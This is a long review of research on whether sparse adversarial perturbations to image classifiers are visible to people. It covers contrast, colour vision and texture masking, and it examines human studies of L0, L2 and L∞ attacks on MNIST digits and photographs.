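Contrast here means the difference in luminance between a spot and its surround, divided by the luminance of the surround. Luminance is the amount of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. On a typical screen it is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 gives off about 22% as much light as a white one. If one pixel in a mid-grey area rises by 0.5 to white, its contrast is about 360%. If it rises by 0.05, one-tenth as much, its contrast is about 23%, roughly one-fifteenth as much.

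The contrast a step produces also depends on the starting pixel value. An increase of 0.05 produces a contrast of about 144% at a pixel value of 0.1, but 13% at 0.9. In a bright room, light reflected from the screen reduces the contrast in dark areas, sometimes by a lot. All these steps count as equal under an L∞ limit on the pixel values.

People can notice a speck without being able to tell what it is. Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025) found in *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes* that viewers needed less contrast to detect brief events added to natural videos than to perceive their shapes correctly. The contrast needed for detection also depended on where and when the event appeared.

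Fine detail is harder to see when it differs only in colour than when it differs in brightness. *The contrast sensitivity of human colour vision* (Mullen, 1985) compared striped patterns that varied only in colour with patterns that varied only in brightness. Above 0.5 stripe pairs per degree of visual angle, people could see the brightness patterns at lower contrast than the colour patterns, and beyond 11 or 12 pairs per degree they could no longer see the colour patterns at all. Rows of native-size pixels in two alternating colours, viewed from 60 cm, form about 21 pairs per degree. By Mullen's measurements, they would blend into one colour if the two colours were equally bright. Enlarged tenfold, the rows form about 2 pairs per degree, which is well within the visible range.

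Ashraf and colleagues found a much finer limit for red and green. Their 89 pixels per degree correspond to about 44 stripe pairs, four times Mullen's figure. One possible reason is that Mullen corrected for the eye's lens spreading different colours apart, which can turn a fine colour pattern into a brightness pattern. Mullen also found that the intensities at which two colours match in brightness depend on how fine the pattern is. Two colours that match in large patches may therefore differ slightly in brightness at the scale of single pixels. On an ordinary screen, a change of colour may come with enough difference in brightness to make it visible.

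Attacks such as CornerSearch set pixels to pure colours, most of which also differ in brightness. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. The table compares each pure colour with a mid-grey surround.

| Pixel colour | Luminance compared with white | Contrast with mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| White | 100% | +360% |
| Yellow | 93% | +326% |
| Cyan | 79% | +262% |
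| Green | 72% | +229% |
| Magenta | 28% | +31% |
| Red | 21% | −2% |
| Blue | 7% | −67% |
| Black | 0% | −100% |

A red pixel on mid-grey differs from its surround in colour but hardly in brightness, so it should be much harder to see at native size than a green one. Both would be obvious in an enlarged figure. On a white wall, the red pixel would also be much darker than its surround, so it would no longer be harder to see than the green one.

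### Texture and plain surfaces

A white pixel that gravel would mask is easy to see in a smooth sky. Neighbouring sky pixels may differ by one or two brightness levels, so a pixel 40 levels brighter is the only sharp feature in the area. People find it almost at once, however large the sky is, an effect psychologists call pop-out. In gravel, neighbouring pixels may differ by 60 levels, so a viewer has to inspect the bright points one at a time.

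Texture masks moderate changes better than extreme ones. In an image of gravel, a pixel changed by 40 levels stays within the range of the stones' colours, but a pure white or magenta pixel usually falls outside it. Minimising the number of changed pixels favours extreme values, so the sparsest attacks lose some of the masking that texture could provide. Visibility also depends on where the changes are, and a classifier may be most sensitive to pixels in smooth areas, which have little texture to hide them.

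Measurements of masking in photographs depend on the task. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out that many early studies let observers compare a picture with and without the target, which people can rarely do in daily life. More recent studies have used a yes/no task and shown each picture only briefly.

### Why figures in papers are poor evidence

Many researchers support claims about visibility by printing examples, which can mislead in either direction, as the table of viewing angles shows. If a CIFAR-10 thumbnail and an ImageNet photograph are both printed 25 mm wide, a pixel covers 6.7 arcminutes in the thumbnail and 1.0 in the photograph. Compared with native size on a desktop monitor, the printed thumbnail is almost five times as large and the printed photograph is a third smaller. Readers will find specks in the thumbnail more obvious than someone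 viewing the original file on a monitor would, and may miss specks in the photograph that such a viewer would see.

Software can alter how the changed pixels look. When a program shrinks a picture, it often averages neighbouring pixels, so a lone white pixel turns light grey. When it enlarges a picture, it may draw each pixel as a hard-edged square or blend it into its neighbours. Compression can blur the changed pixel further. Readers also zoom in by different amounts. Some figures exaggerate the changes on purpose. Shirian and colleagues multiply the perturbations in one figure by 16 and warn that it does not show their real appearance.

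Readers of a printed figure also know from the caption that an attack has changed the picture, and they can often compare it with the original beside it. If they still cannot find the change, that is fairly good evidence that it is hard to see at that size. But finding it at once in an enlarged thumbnail is little evidence of how visible it would be at the thumbnail's native width of 8 mm.

### When very sparse changes go unnoticed

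Modas and colleagues judged the visibility of SparseFool's changes by looking at examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at three levels of sparsity. In the sparsest examples, they found the change either imperceptible or easy to ignore, as with a single altered pixel. The noise became more visible as more pixels changed, and in some pictures it was "far from imperceptible". They report no test with other viewers. In his later thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), Modas calls perceptibility subjective, and in a figure caption he describes one sparse change and two dense ones as all hardly distinguishable to a human observer.

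Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, by contrast, simply call sparse perturbations visible. Modas and colleagues themselves describe the results of earlier sparse attacks as "quite perceptible", because these attacks concentrated strong noise on a few pixels. So changing few pixels cannot be the only reason SparseFool's sparsest changes looked so mild.

SparseFool moves each colour value only as far as necessary, so one modest change may be enough for an image with a very small margin. With a margin of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4, a single value has to move by only 0.25. An image with a large margin needs many changes, most of which push a value to the end of its range. The sparsest examples may therefore also have the weakest individual changes, so comparing them with denser examples by eye cannot separate the effect of the number of changes from the effect of their size.

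The method can also change only one of a pixel's three colour values. Raising only the blue value of a mid-grey pixel to its maximum produces a luminance contrast of about 26%, while doing the same with only the green value produces about 257%. The two changes have the same magnitude, and each counts as one changed pixel and one changed colour value.

The one-pixel examples are not typical either. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool usually changed 1.07% to 1.27% of the pixels, or 11 to 13 out of 1,024. On ImageNet it usually changed 0.14% to 0.29%, or roughly 70 to 145 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. The favourable judgement applies to pictures that needed fewer changes than these.

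People may see a change and still dismiss it. Modas and colleagues could therefore be right that people pay no attention to a single altered pixel in everyday use, while Croce and colleagues are right that people can see it.

The claim that people won't notice a sparse perturbation is most plausible for a single, moderate change to a detailed photograph shown at native size. At 60 cm, a photograph 224 pixels wide spans more than 5 degrees of visual angle, so a viewer looks at it in several glances and may never look directly at the changed pixel. The pixel is also harder to notice if the background is textured, the change is mainly in blue, the viewer is farther away, or the original isn't available for comparison. Even then, a careful viewer might notice it.

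The opposite judgement is most plausible for black or white pixels on a smooth surface, especially when the thumbnail is enlarged. Even at native size, a thumbnail does little to hide a speck from a viewer who is looking for it. The whole picture spans only three-quarters of a degree of visual angle, so it fits inside the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision.

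## Whether the number of changed pixels predicts what people see

A count of changed pixels leaves out their size on the screen, their contrast and their surroundings, but it could still be a useful guide if pictures with few changed pixels nearly always looked like their originals. Researchers have often assumed that they do. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, all widely cited, measured attacks with p-norms, a family of distances that includes L1, L2, L∞ and, loosely, L0. Of the 27, 20% assumed without evidence that these distances fit human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason. The idea remains current. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers often cite sparsity as a desirable property for imperceptible perturbations.

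### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Sharif and colleagues split the assumption into two claims about a limit of k changed pixels. The first is that the limit is sufficient for similarity, meaning that every altered image within it looks similar to its original. The second is that the limit is necessary, meaning that every altered image that looks similar to its original falls within it. One counterexample would refute either claim.

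If staying within the pixel limit is not sufficient for a change to go unnoticed, an attacker who relies on the limit may produce pictures that people spot or interpret differently, and a defender may train a classifier to keep the old label on a picture that now shows something else. If staying within the limit is not necessary, the attacker overlooks some changes that people would not have noticed, and the defender leaves the classifier vulnerable to them.

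Only sufficiency is directly relevant to whether sparse perturbations are imperceptible. Necessity matters for the broader idea that L0 size measures similarity, which would mean that a picture with more changed pixels must look less like its original.

### A slight shift changes nearly every pixel

Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel gives almost every position the colour of its neighbour. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, both 32 by 32 colour pictures that had been slightly shifted and rotated. A classifier mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 size of the change was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ size was at least 0.87 out of 1.

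People who see only the moved dog have no reason to suspect a change, and they still call it a dog. A change can therefore have a large L0 size and still preserve the label and be undetectable without the original. The example is weaker for the strictest sense of "imperceptible", because someone who has the original may notice that the dog has moved.

In an experiment by Sen and colleagues, participants compared a changed photograph of a panda with the original, which they could go back to as often as they liked. Even so, half of them reported no difference until every colour value in the photograph had changed by 9 levels out of 255. That change has the largest possible L0 size.

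*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) works around the problem with a similarity score that first aligns the two pictures, so that small shifts and rotations do not count as differences. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) exploits the problem with attacks that change colours or textures by large amounts. It reports how often people preferred the altered picture, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The colour attack scored 0.44 to 0.48 and the texture attack 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary dense attack with similarly large changes. Preference is an indirect test of visibility, though, since a viewer may notice that a car has changed colour and not mind.

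### Digits that people misread

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency in three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with 399 participants in total. The L0 study had 201 participants and used 75 handwritten digits, chosen at random from the MNIST test images that a classifier labeled correctly. The classifier was among the most attack-resistant known at the time and labeled 98.8% of all test digits correctly.

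Each participant saw one of three kinds of picture:

- The first group, 73 people, saw the unaltered digits.
- The second group, 59 people, saw digits altered by the saliency-map attack, which could change up to 15% of the pixels. It succeeded on 68 of the 75 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 784.
- The third group, 69 people, saw digits that a member of the research team had edited by hand in a photo editor, with feedback from the classifier. The editor tried to make both people and the classifier misread each digit while changing as few pixels as possible, and changed 4.48% on average, or about 35.

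Participants each labelled 25 pictures with one of the ten digits and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The L2 and L∞ studies had the same structure but used CIFAR-10 photographs, and a program rather than a person made the misleading versions. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Distance limited | Participants per group | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
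|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 73, 59, 69 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 25, 38, 36 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 36, 31, 32 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits had slightly fewer changed pixels than those altered by the saliency-map attack, yet people gave them their original label only 3% of the time, compared with 97% for the attack. The majority answer was wrong for every hand-edited digit. The saliency-map attack did not measurably change what people read, since the difference between 97% and the 95% for unaltered digits could easily be chance.

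The people who misread the hand-edited digits were also sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 4.19, compared with 4.47 for the unaltered digits. The edited digits were easy to read, but people read them as different digits. In the other two studies, confidence in the misleading pictures fell to about 3, which suggests that many of those photographs were hard to recognise.

Sharif and colleagues caution that this result shows only that the usual limits permit changes that are visible or that alter what a picture shows, not that earlier attacks produced such changes. They add that a lower limit might be enough to prevent them, but might also rule out many successful attacks. Someone allowed to change only three or four pixels could rarely turn one digit into another, but the saliency-map attack needed about ten times as many.

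A lower limit would help only with the label, since people can see even a single white pixel on a smooth dark surface.

### Raising a change until people notice it

Sen and colleagues tested visibility directly, using photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They prepared ten perturbation directions for each photograph. A direction specifies which colour values change and in what proportions, and a single number called the scale sets the strength of the change.

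Eight of the directions changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so each could move by 128 levels without leaving the permitted range. Two directions changed a single red value, either in the centre or at a random position. Four changed 288 colour values:

- the red values of 288 scattered pixels
- the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes
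- all three colours of 96 scattered pixels
- all three colours of a central block of 8 by 12 pixels.

Another direction changed a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, and one changed the entire picture. The last two of the ten directions came from standard dense attacks.

Participants raised the scale one step at a time with an arrow key until the picture looked different from the original, without knowing what would change. If they saw nothing at 128 levels, they could give up. To check attention, Sen and colleagues added four trials in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20, and they kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

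L0, the number of changed values, does not by itself determine whether people see a change. In each trial in one of the eight equal-change directions, that number stays the same from the first key press to the last. If visibility depended only on it, participants would see the change at the first step or never. They typically noticed it partway through the trial, once it was larger, and at a different scale for each direction.

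| Photograph | Change | Pixels | Colour values | Median level at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red only, scattered | 288 | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red only, around the eyes | 288 | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | all colours, 8 by 12 block | 96 | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | all colours, 101 by 101 square | 10,201 | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | red only, scattered | 288 | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all colours, scattered | 96 | 288 | 31 |
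| Panda | all colours, 101 by 101 square | 10,201 | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | all colours, entire picture | 89,401 | 268,203 | 9.5 |

### Equal counts with different thresholds

Two comparisons in the table rule out more than L0. When s colour values each change by a levels, the p-norm of the change is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s have equal p-norms only if a is also equal, so if any p-norm matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. In the cat image, people noticed 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels and 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. If position made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Sen and colleagues had expected a gap because people look at eyes.

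On the panda image, people noticed red-only changes at a magnitude of 57.5 levels and changes to all three colours at 31. Both altered 288 colour values. The red-only changes covered three times as many pixels (288 compared with 96), but they needed almost twice the magnitude for people to see them, probably because red contributes little to a pixel's brightness.

The background also affects how visible a change is. In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) changed a block of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 levels, once in a smooth part of a photograph and once in a textured part. They judged the first change easy to detect and the second hard to recognise, although both have the same size by every p-norm.

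The number of changed pixels partly predicts visibility when the magnitude is fixed. Participants generally noticed a change at a lower level when it affected more colour values, and Modas likewise found SparseFool's perturbations more visible as more pixels changed. The panda photograph is an exception in the table. People noticed a change to its central square at 6 levels, but a change to the entire photograph only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

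An attack that changes fewer pixels than another can be easier to see, because it may change each pixel more. Croce and Hein compared an attack that limits only the number of changed pixels with versions that also limit how far each pixel can change. The first attack produced the sparsest changes, but they were also the easiest to recognise.

### What the experiment says in favour of sparse changes

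Some of the results support the claim that people miss sparse changes. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, tested changing one pixel's red value by half its range. Participants knew that something in the picture would change, but they gave up without seeing it in 50.8% of trials when the pixel was in the centre and in 51.6% when its position was random.

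People reported a difference in the other half of the trials, although some of those reports may have been guesses. A one-pixel attack can also change all three colours, and by more than 128 levels, which should make the change easier to see.

The 8 by 12 block on the cat is a stronger example, because it also fooled a classifier. A standard ImageNet network called the cat a lynx from 20 levels upward, but the median participant noticed nothing until 35. Between those levels, changing 96 of 89,401 pixels, about 0.1%, made the network misclassify the cat while half of the participants had not yet noticed the change. A common L∞ limit of 8 levels would exclude this attack but permit a dense attack on the panda that people noticed when the largest change was 4 levels.

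A moderate sparse change can go unseen while a much weaker dense change is visible. The number of changed pixels helps explain this difference only when considered together with the magnitude of the change.

### Other distances

Sen and colleagues also tested three distances that are not p-norms. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of values into the other's. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The third distance compares a deep network's internal representations of the two pictures.

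If a distance measure matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would be equally far from the original. The published version therefore divides the largest of these distances among the ten directions by the smallest, so a perfect measure would give 1. The figures below use the level at which a quarter of participants had noticed the change, so that the many trials in which people gave up don't distort the result.

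| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 84,379 | 23,752 | 31,787 |
| L2 | 163 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| 3-norm | 20.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| L∞ | 17.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 79,777 | 23,300 | 30,031 |
| 1 − SSIM | 16,353 | 255,502 | 68,609 |
| Deep-network distance (L2) | 704 | 355 | 329 |

The 3-norm (the p-norm with p = 3) came closest for the macaw and the cat, and L∞ came closest for the panda. In the earlier version of the study, the 3-norm had the least overall variation of the measures tested. But even the 3-norm's best ratio was 5.7, meaning that it measured one just-noticeable change as almost six times as large as another.

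The published tables have no row for L0, but its ratio can be worked out from the experiment's design. The smallest change altered one colour value and the largest altered all 268,203, so the ratio is at least 268,203 for every photograph, worse than any figure in the tables. This comparison is somewhat unfair to L0, because Sen and colleagues chose directions with very different counts. Directions with similar counts would have given a much lower ratio, but L0 would still not have captured the differences between changes to eyes and changes to scattered pixels.

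The success of the 3-norm suggests that the number of changed pixels affects visibility only weakly. By the formula above, doubling the magnitude of every change doubles the 3-norm, but doubling it by changing more values takes eight times as many. An attack that halves each change and doubles the number of pixels therefore reduces its 3-norm by about 37%. If the 3-norm is even a rough guide to visibility, an attacker who wants to avoid notice should often change more pixels by less, which raises the L0 size.

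Sharif and colleagues report that SSIM can be low for images that look alike and high for images that look different. On a scale where 1 means identical, the moved horse and its original score 0.36. A portrait with one actor's face swapped for another's scores 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the same portrait with added noise.

They also point out that combining distances only partly helps. Suppose, for example, that an altered picture must have a small L0 size and also stay under a cap on each change. The cap can exclude obvious specks, so the two limits together may be sufficient where the count alone was not. But they can't be necessary, because the shifted dog still exceeds the L0 limit.

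### Whether the misleading digits were a fair test

A person, rather than an ordinary attack, made the digits that people misread, and did so to change what they showed. People correctly read the digits altered by the saliency-map attack. The 97% result is therefore the better guide to what a typical sparse attack does to a digit, and it favours the view that such attacks preserve the label.

It would be wrong, however, to dismiss the edited digits as something only a patient human editor could make. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, automated the process. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, give the details. To alter an 8, the program:

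1. takes every training digit that is not an 8 and tries small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size
2. picks the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3
3. marks the pixels where the two differ by more than half the range, and groups them into clusters
4. applies different combinations of clusters to the 8, and keeps the one that a generative network rates as the most plausible new digit.

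The final step drops changes that do not help create the new digit, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label. They report success for 55 of 100 digits, with an average of 25.9 changed pixels, or 3.3% of the picture. The true count may be 48, because both versions of the paper say that 34 digits kept their label and 18 produced no agreement, and the text of the earlier version gives 48. Either way, a program with no human help changed how people read about half the digits, and it used fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack needed to fool a classifier.

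These digits matter most for defences, because a classifier that resists every change within an L0 limit has to give the original label to all pictures within that limit, including those that people now read differently. Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers on the digits whose meaning had changed. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of them, while one designed to resist L0 attacks agreed on only 38%. The ordinary classifier's figure was 54% in the earlier version, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the ordinary classifier agreed with people more often in both versions.

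They also prove that no simple distance can avoid this. A distance is aligned with human labels if, for every picture x, all pictures with the same label are closer to x than any picture with a different label. Someone with such a distance and one example of each digit could label any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and counting pixels is much too simple for that.

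### From thumbnails to photographs

MNIST digits are unusually easy to turn into other digits because they consist of thin, nearly white strokes on black, and changing a few dozen pixels can add or remove a stroke. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, SparseFool usually changed no more than about 145 pixels. That many pixels would fill a square 12 pixels wide, which could hide a distant bird but not a dog that fills the picture.

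Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any image collection with small objects, since a small change can cover the object. In one of their examples, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, but they measured that change by L2 and do not give the number of pixels. For photographs with as few changed pixels as in typical sparse attacks, the argument that L0 permits changes of meaning is therefore sound in principle but has little experimental support.

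Participants in the L0 study had to choose one of ten digits, which raises another doubt, because a forced choice can make a guess look like recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a labelling test that adds a "Cannot tell" button for this reason. The test also enlarges every thumbnail to 256 by 256 screen pixels with hard edges, so that everyone judges the same magnification. Guessing can't explain the results for the hand-edited digits, however, because it would have produced about 10% correct answers. Participants were right 3% of the time and were confident in their wrong answers. The doubt is more serious for the L2 study, where 57% correct answers and low confidence could mean that some photographs had become unrecognisable.

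The evidence on visibility comes from full-sized photographs. Participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues viewed them on desktops, laptops or tablets, and none used a phone. L0's failure to predict when they noticed a change therefore does not depend on enlarged thumbnails. However, the experiment used only three photographs, all of animals, a limitation that Sen and colleagues acknowledge.

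### The effect of watching the change grow

Participants in the experiment watched the change grow, whereas an inspector who checks pictures before a classifier uses them sees only the finished picture, often without the original. Stepping back and forth probably helped participants notice the change, because the changed pixels blinked as in a flicker test. Moving forward slowly may have made it harder to notice, since each step in the eight equal-change directions moved a changed colour value by only one level. The medians of 62 and 37 therefore can't serve as limits below which an inspector would miss a change.

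The comparisons between directions are more reliable, because participants used the same procedure for all of them. The difference of 25 levels between scattered pixels and eyes is also far larger than the error of about two steps that the attention checks allowed. One remaining weakness is that Sen and colleagues showed everyone the trials in the same shuffled order, so practice with a photograph may have made some later changes easier to find.

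The argument against L0 requires only that people miss a change at one magnitude and see it at another while the number of changed pixels stays the same, so it does not depend on the exact thresholds. Watching the change grow could shift the magnitude at which people notice it, but seems unlikely to create the difference in visibility.

A study of still pictures supports the same conclusion. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people 360 attacked photographs, each beside its original, on a calibrated laboratory set-up. Participants rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying", and the average ratings covered the entire scale. The six attacks were types that usually alter nearly every pixel, so many pictures that people rated very differently must have had close to the maximum number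 of changed pixels. This suggests that a perturbation can be invisible without changing only a few pixels. Because none of the attacks was sparse, the study doesn't show whether changing only a few pixels is enough to make a perturbation invisible.

To find out what an inspector would see, researchers would have to show people one picture at a time, without the original, as Fazlija and colleagues do when they test whether altered images look real. People might then pay even more attention to the eyes, or they might accept a reddish eye as part of the cat. The result for a single red value is easier to extend. Half of the attempts to find it failed even though people could switch back to the original, so someone who sees only the altered photograph would probably miss it more often.

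## What people notice in images made by sparse attacks

Papernot and colleagues showed people digits made by their saliency-map attack without the originals, as an inspector would see them. But they asked people what each picture showed, not whether it had been altered.

### Naming digits with added specks

In one study, 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. One group of 74 people saw 222 unaltered MNIST digits. Another group of 184 saw 1,707 digits in which the attack had turned varying numbers of pixels fully white.

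| Digits shown | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not stated | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels. The average successful attack changed about 4%, or 32 pixels, which is well within the range where most people still read the digit correctly. The 90% figure combines all the digits below the threshold, so people may have done better on those with 32 changed pixels.

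In a further experiment, 203 people saw 5,355 digits in which the strength of the changes varied. When the attack changed each chosen pixel's value by at most 0.7 of the full range, people read the digits about as well as unaltered ones. When the changes were at full strength, people read about 90% of the digits correctly.

The participant numbers are inconsistent. The three groups total 461 people, not 349, and each person was supposed to see three digits, which fits only the group shown unaltered digits (74 × 3 = 222). Papernot and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but some people may have taken part more than once. That would have given them practice, but it is unlikely to explain why correct answers fell so sharply above the threshold.

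The experiment tested whether people still classified the altered digits correctly, and for most digits they did. Papernot and colleagues concluded from this that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". That doesn't follow, since someone who sees white specks around a 4 will still call it a 4.

The researchers' own observations suggest that the naming task did not capture differences in visibility. In the examples they looked at, darkened pixels seemed harder to see than brightened ones, yet at full strength people correctly named 90.5% of the darkened digits and 90% of the brightened ones. The researchers also noticed that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the altered digits than in the unaltered ones, as one would expect of isolated specks, and suggested that software could use this to detect the attack.

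### Naming, matching and rating the same digits

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, gave people three tasks instead of one. They tested 300 people on digits from the saliency-map attack and another 300 on digits from a dense attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction harms the classifier. Each person completed 70 trials of each task, without a time limit:

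- Naming: the person saw one digit and typed what it was.
- Matching: the person saw two pictures and said whether they showed the same digit.
- Rating: the person saw two pictures and rated their similarity from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("identical").

The table gives the share of correct answers in the naming and matching tasks.

| Task | Pictures | Saliency-map attack | Dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|
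| Naming | unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Naming | altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Matching | original and an exact copy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Matching | original and its altered version | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Matching | altered digit and a real example of the classifier's wrong answer | 99.7% | 94.8% |

The sparse changes reduced correct naming by only 2.6 percentage points, even though Harding and colleagues had picked the digits with the largest total change. That total, the L1 size, averaged 54 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. No pixel can contribute more than 1, so the attack must have changed at least 54 pixels per picture on average, compared with 32 for a typical successful attack.

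People named images correctly less often after the dense attack (82.7%) than after the sparse one (94.2%). But the dense attack's total change averaged 296, or about 96 levels out of 255 per pixel, which is five and a half times the sparse attack's total. The accuracy gap therefore does not show that sparse changes interfere less with naming than dense changes of comparable size.

Harding and colleagues call the matching task "discrimination", which could mislead a reader looking for evidence on visibility. The correct answer for an original and its altered version was "same", because both showed the same digit. A person would have scored 100% whether they saw every speck or none.

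In the rating task, people rated altered digits as less similar to their originals when the total change was larger. The ratings fell by 0.021 points per unit of change, or about 1.8 points between the least altered digit (a total of 14) and the most altered (100). The published test statistic implies that total change accounts for about half of the variation in ratings between pairs. However, total change did not significantly predict whether people named or matched the digits correctly.

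Harding and colleagues conclude that people noticed the changes, and that naming a digit correctly is not evidence that they missed them. The ratings support this, because people gave lower ratings to digits with more specks, which they could not have done if the specks had been invisible.

Similarity ratings don't show whether people would detect an attack. Participants had the original in front of them, which an inspector would not. The scale also has no point at which a change becomes visible, so one person might give an 8 after counting twenty specks and deciding they hardly mattered, and another because something seemed vaguely different. Researchers could turn the ratings into a test by counting every score below 10 as "I see a difference" and checking how often people gave such scores to exact copies. That requires individual scores, but Harding and colleagues report averages. Even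 then, the test would measure only whether people can distinguish the altered digit from its original.

The rating and naming tasks were also poor substitutes for each other. People who rated altered digits as more similar to the originals were slightly better at naming digits, but the correlation was only 0.15, so differences in one score explain about 2% of the differences in the other.

Harding and colleagues mistakenly give 97.4% and 95.3% as Papernot and colleagues' results for adversarial digits, when these are the results for unaltered digits. The earlier result to compare with Harding and colleagues' 94.2% is 90%. Harding and colleagues paid participants a bonus for good performance, which may have raised their figure.

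### Guessing the classifier's mistake

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) provides further evidence that people can see the specks. Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people 100 digits altered by the saliency-map attack, each alongside ten unaltered digits, and asked which digit the machine had mistaken the altered one for. The original digit did not count as an answer, so guessing would be right about one time in nine. Of the participants, 89% did better than chance, and people agreed with the machine more often than chance on 73% of the digits.

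People could hardly have done this without using the added pixels. The shape of the original digit may have helped, since a 4 resembles a 9 even without them, but the attack can aim for any of the nine wrong digits, so shape alone is a poor guide. Zhou and Firestone accept that people's first impression is still the original digit. They asked what people would choose if that answer were unavailable, and they contrast their result with Papernot and colleagues' statement that people cannot perceive the changes.

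The attack changed as many as 14% of the pixels in some digits and often covered important parts of the digit. The experiment therefore shows that people can see and interpret heavy sparse changes to digits, but it doesn't show how few changed pixels they would notice.

### The missing experiment on photographs

White specks are very easy to see on the black background of a digit image. Photographs offer more places to hide altered pixels, but there seems to be no published experiment in which people had to tell photographs with a few altered pixels from unaltered photographs without seeing the originals for comparison. An appendix to some attack paper may include one, but researchers don't routinely evaluate these attacks this way.

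*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026. It lists the measures that good evaluations generally report: the success rate, the number of queries or the running time, computed measures of image similarity, and the shift in the classifier's confidence. The list does not include tests with human observers.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image similarity, shows why a computed score can't replace a human observer. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 × log₁₀(MSE) decibels, where MSE is the average squared change, and a higher score means a closer match. Turning one pixel white in a black picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives an MSE of 1/50,176 and a PSNR of 47 decibels. Changing every pixel by about 1.1 levels out of 255 gives the same score. Most people would quickly spot the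 white pixel on a desktop screen, but hardly anyone would notice the small change to every pixel.

Researchers have made opposite claims about whether people can see the change made by Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack. Morshed and colleagues write that the attack misleads a classifier without perceptibly changing the image. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) states that the changed pixel usually looks like an artifact that the human eye can detect. Croce and Hein write that people might detect sparse changes because the changes are typically large. Each claim is plausible for some images, but none is backed by a measurement of how often people notice the change.

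The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Sen and colleagues. People who could go back to the original failed to find a single altered red value in about half the trials. The experiment included no unaltered photographs, so it can't show how often people would have reported a change that wasn't there.

Zhou and Firestone also tested 22 photographs altered by an attack called LaVAN, which can change as little as 2% of the pixels, all in one area near the edge. In all eight experiments, people chose the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance would predict. But LaVAN's changes form a compact patch of noise, and some of these patches, unlike scattered pixels, look like tiny pictures of the wrong object.

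Another patch attack, *IAP*, had a detection rate of 4.2% when people compared altered and clean photographs side by side. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples, so ignorance of such attacks does not explain the result. Each participant judged ten pairs from this attack and ten from an older one with conspicuous patches. Seeing the obvious patches may have led participants to expect equally obvious changes and to answer "both look clean" when they saw subtler ones. A group that judged only the subtler patches might have found more of them.

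### Altered or clean, one image at a time

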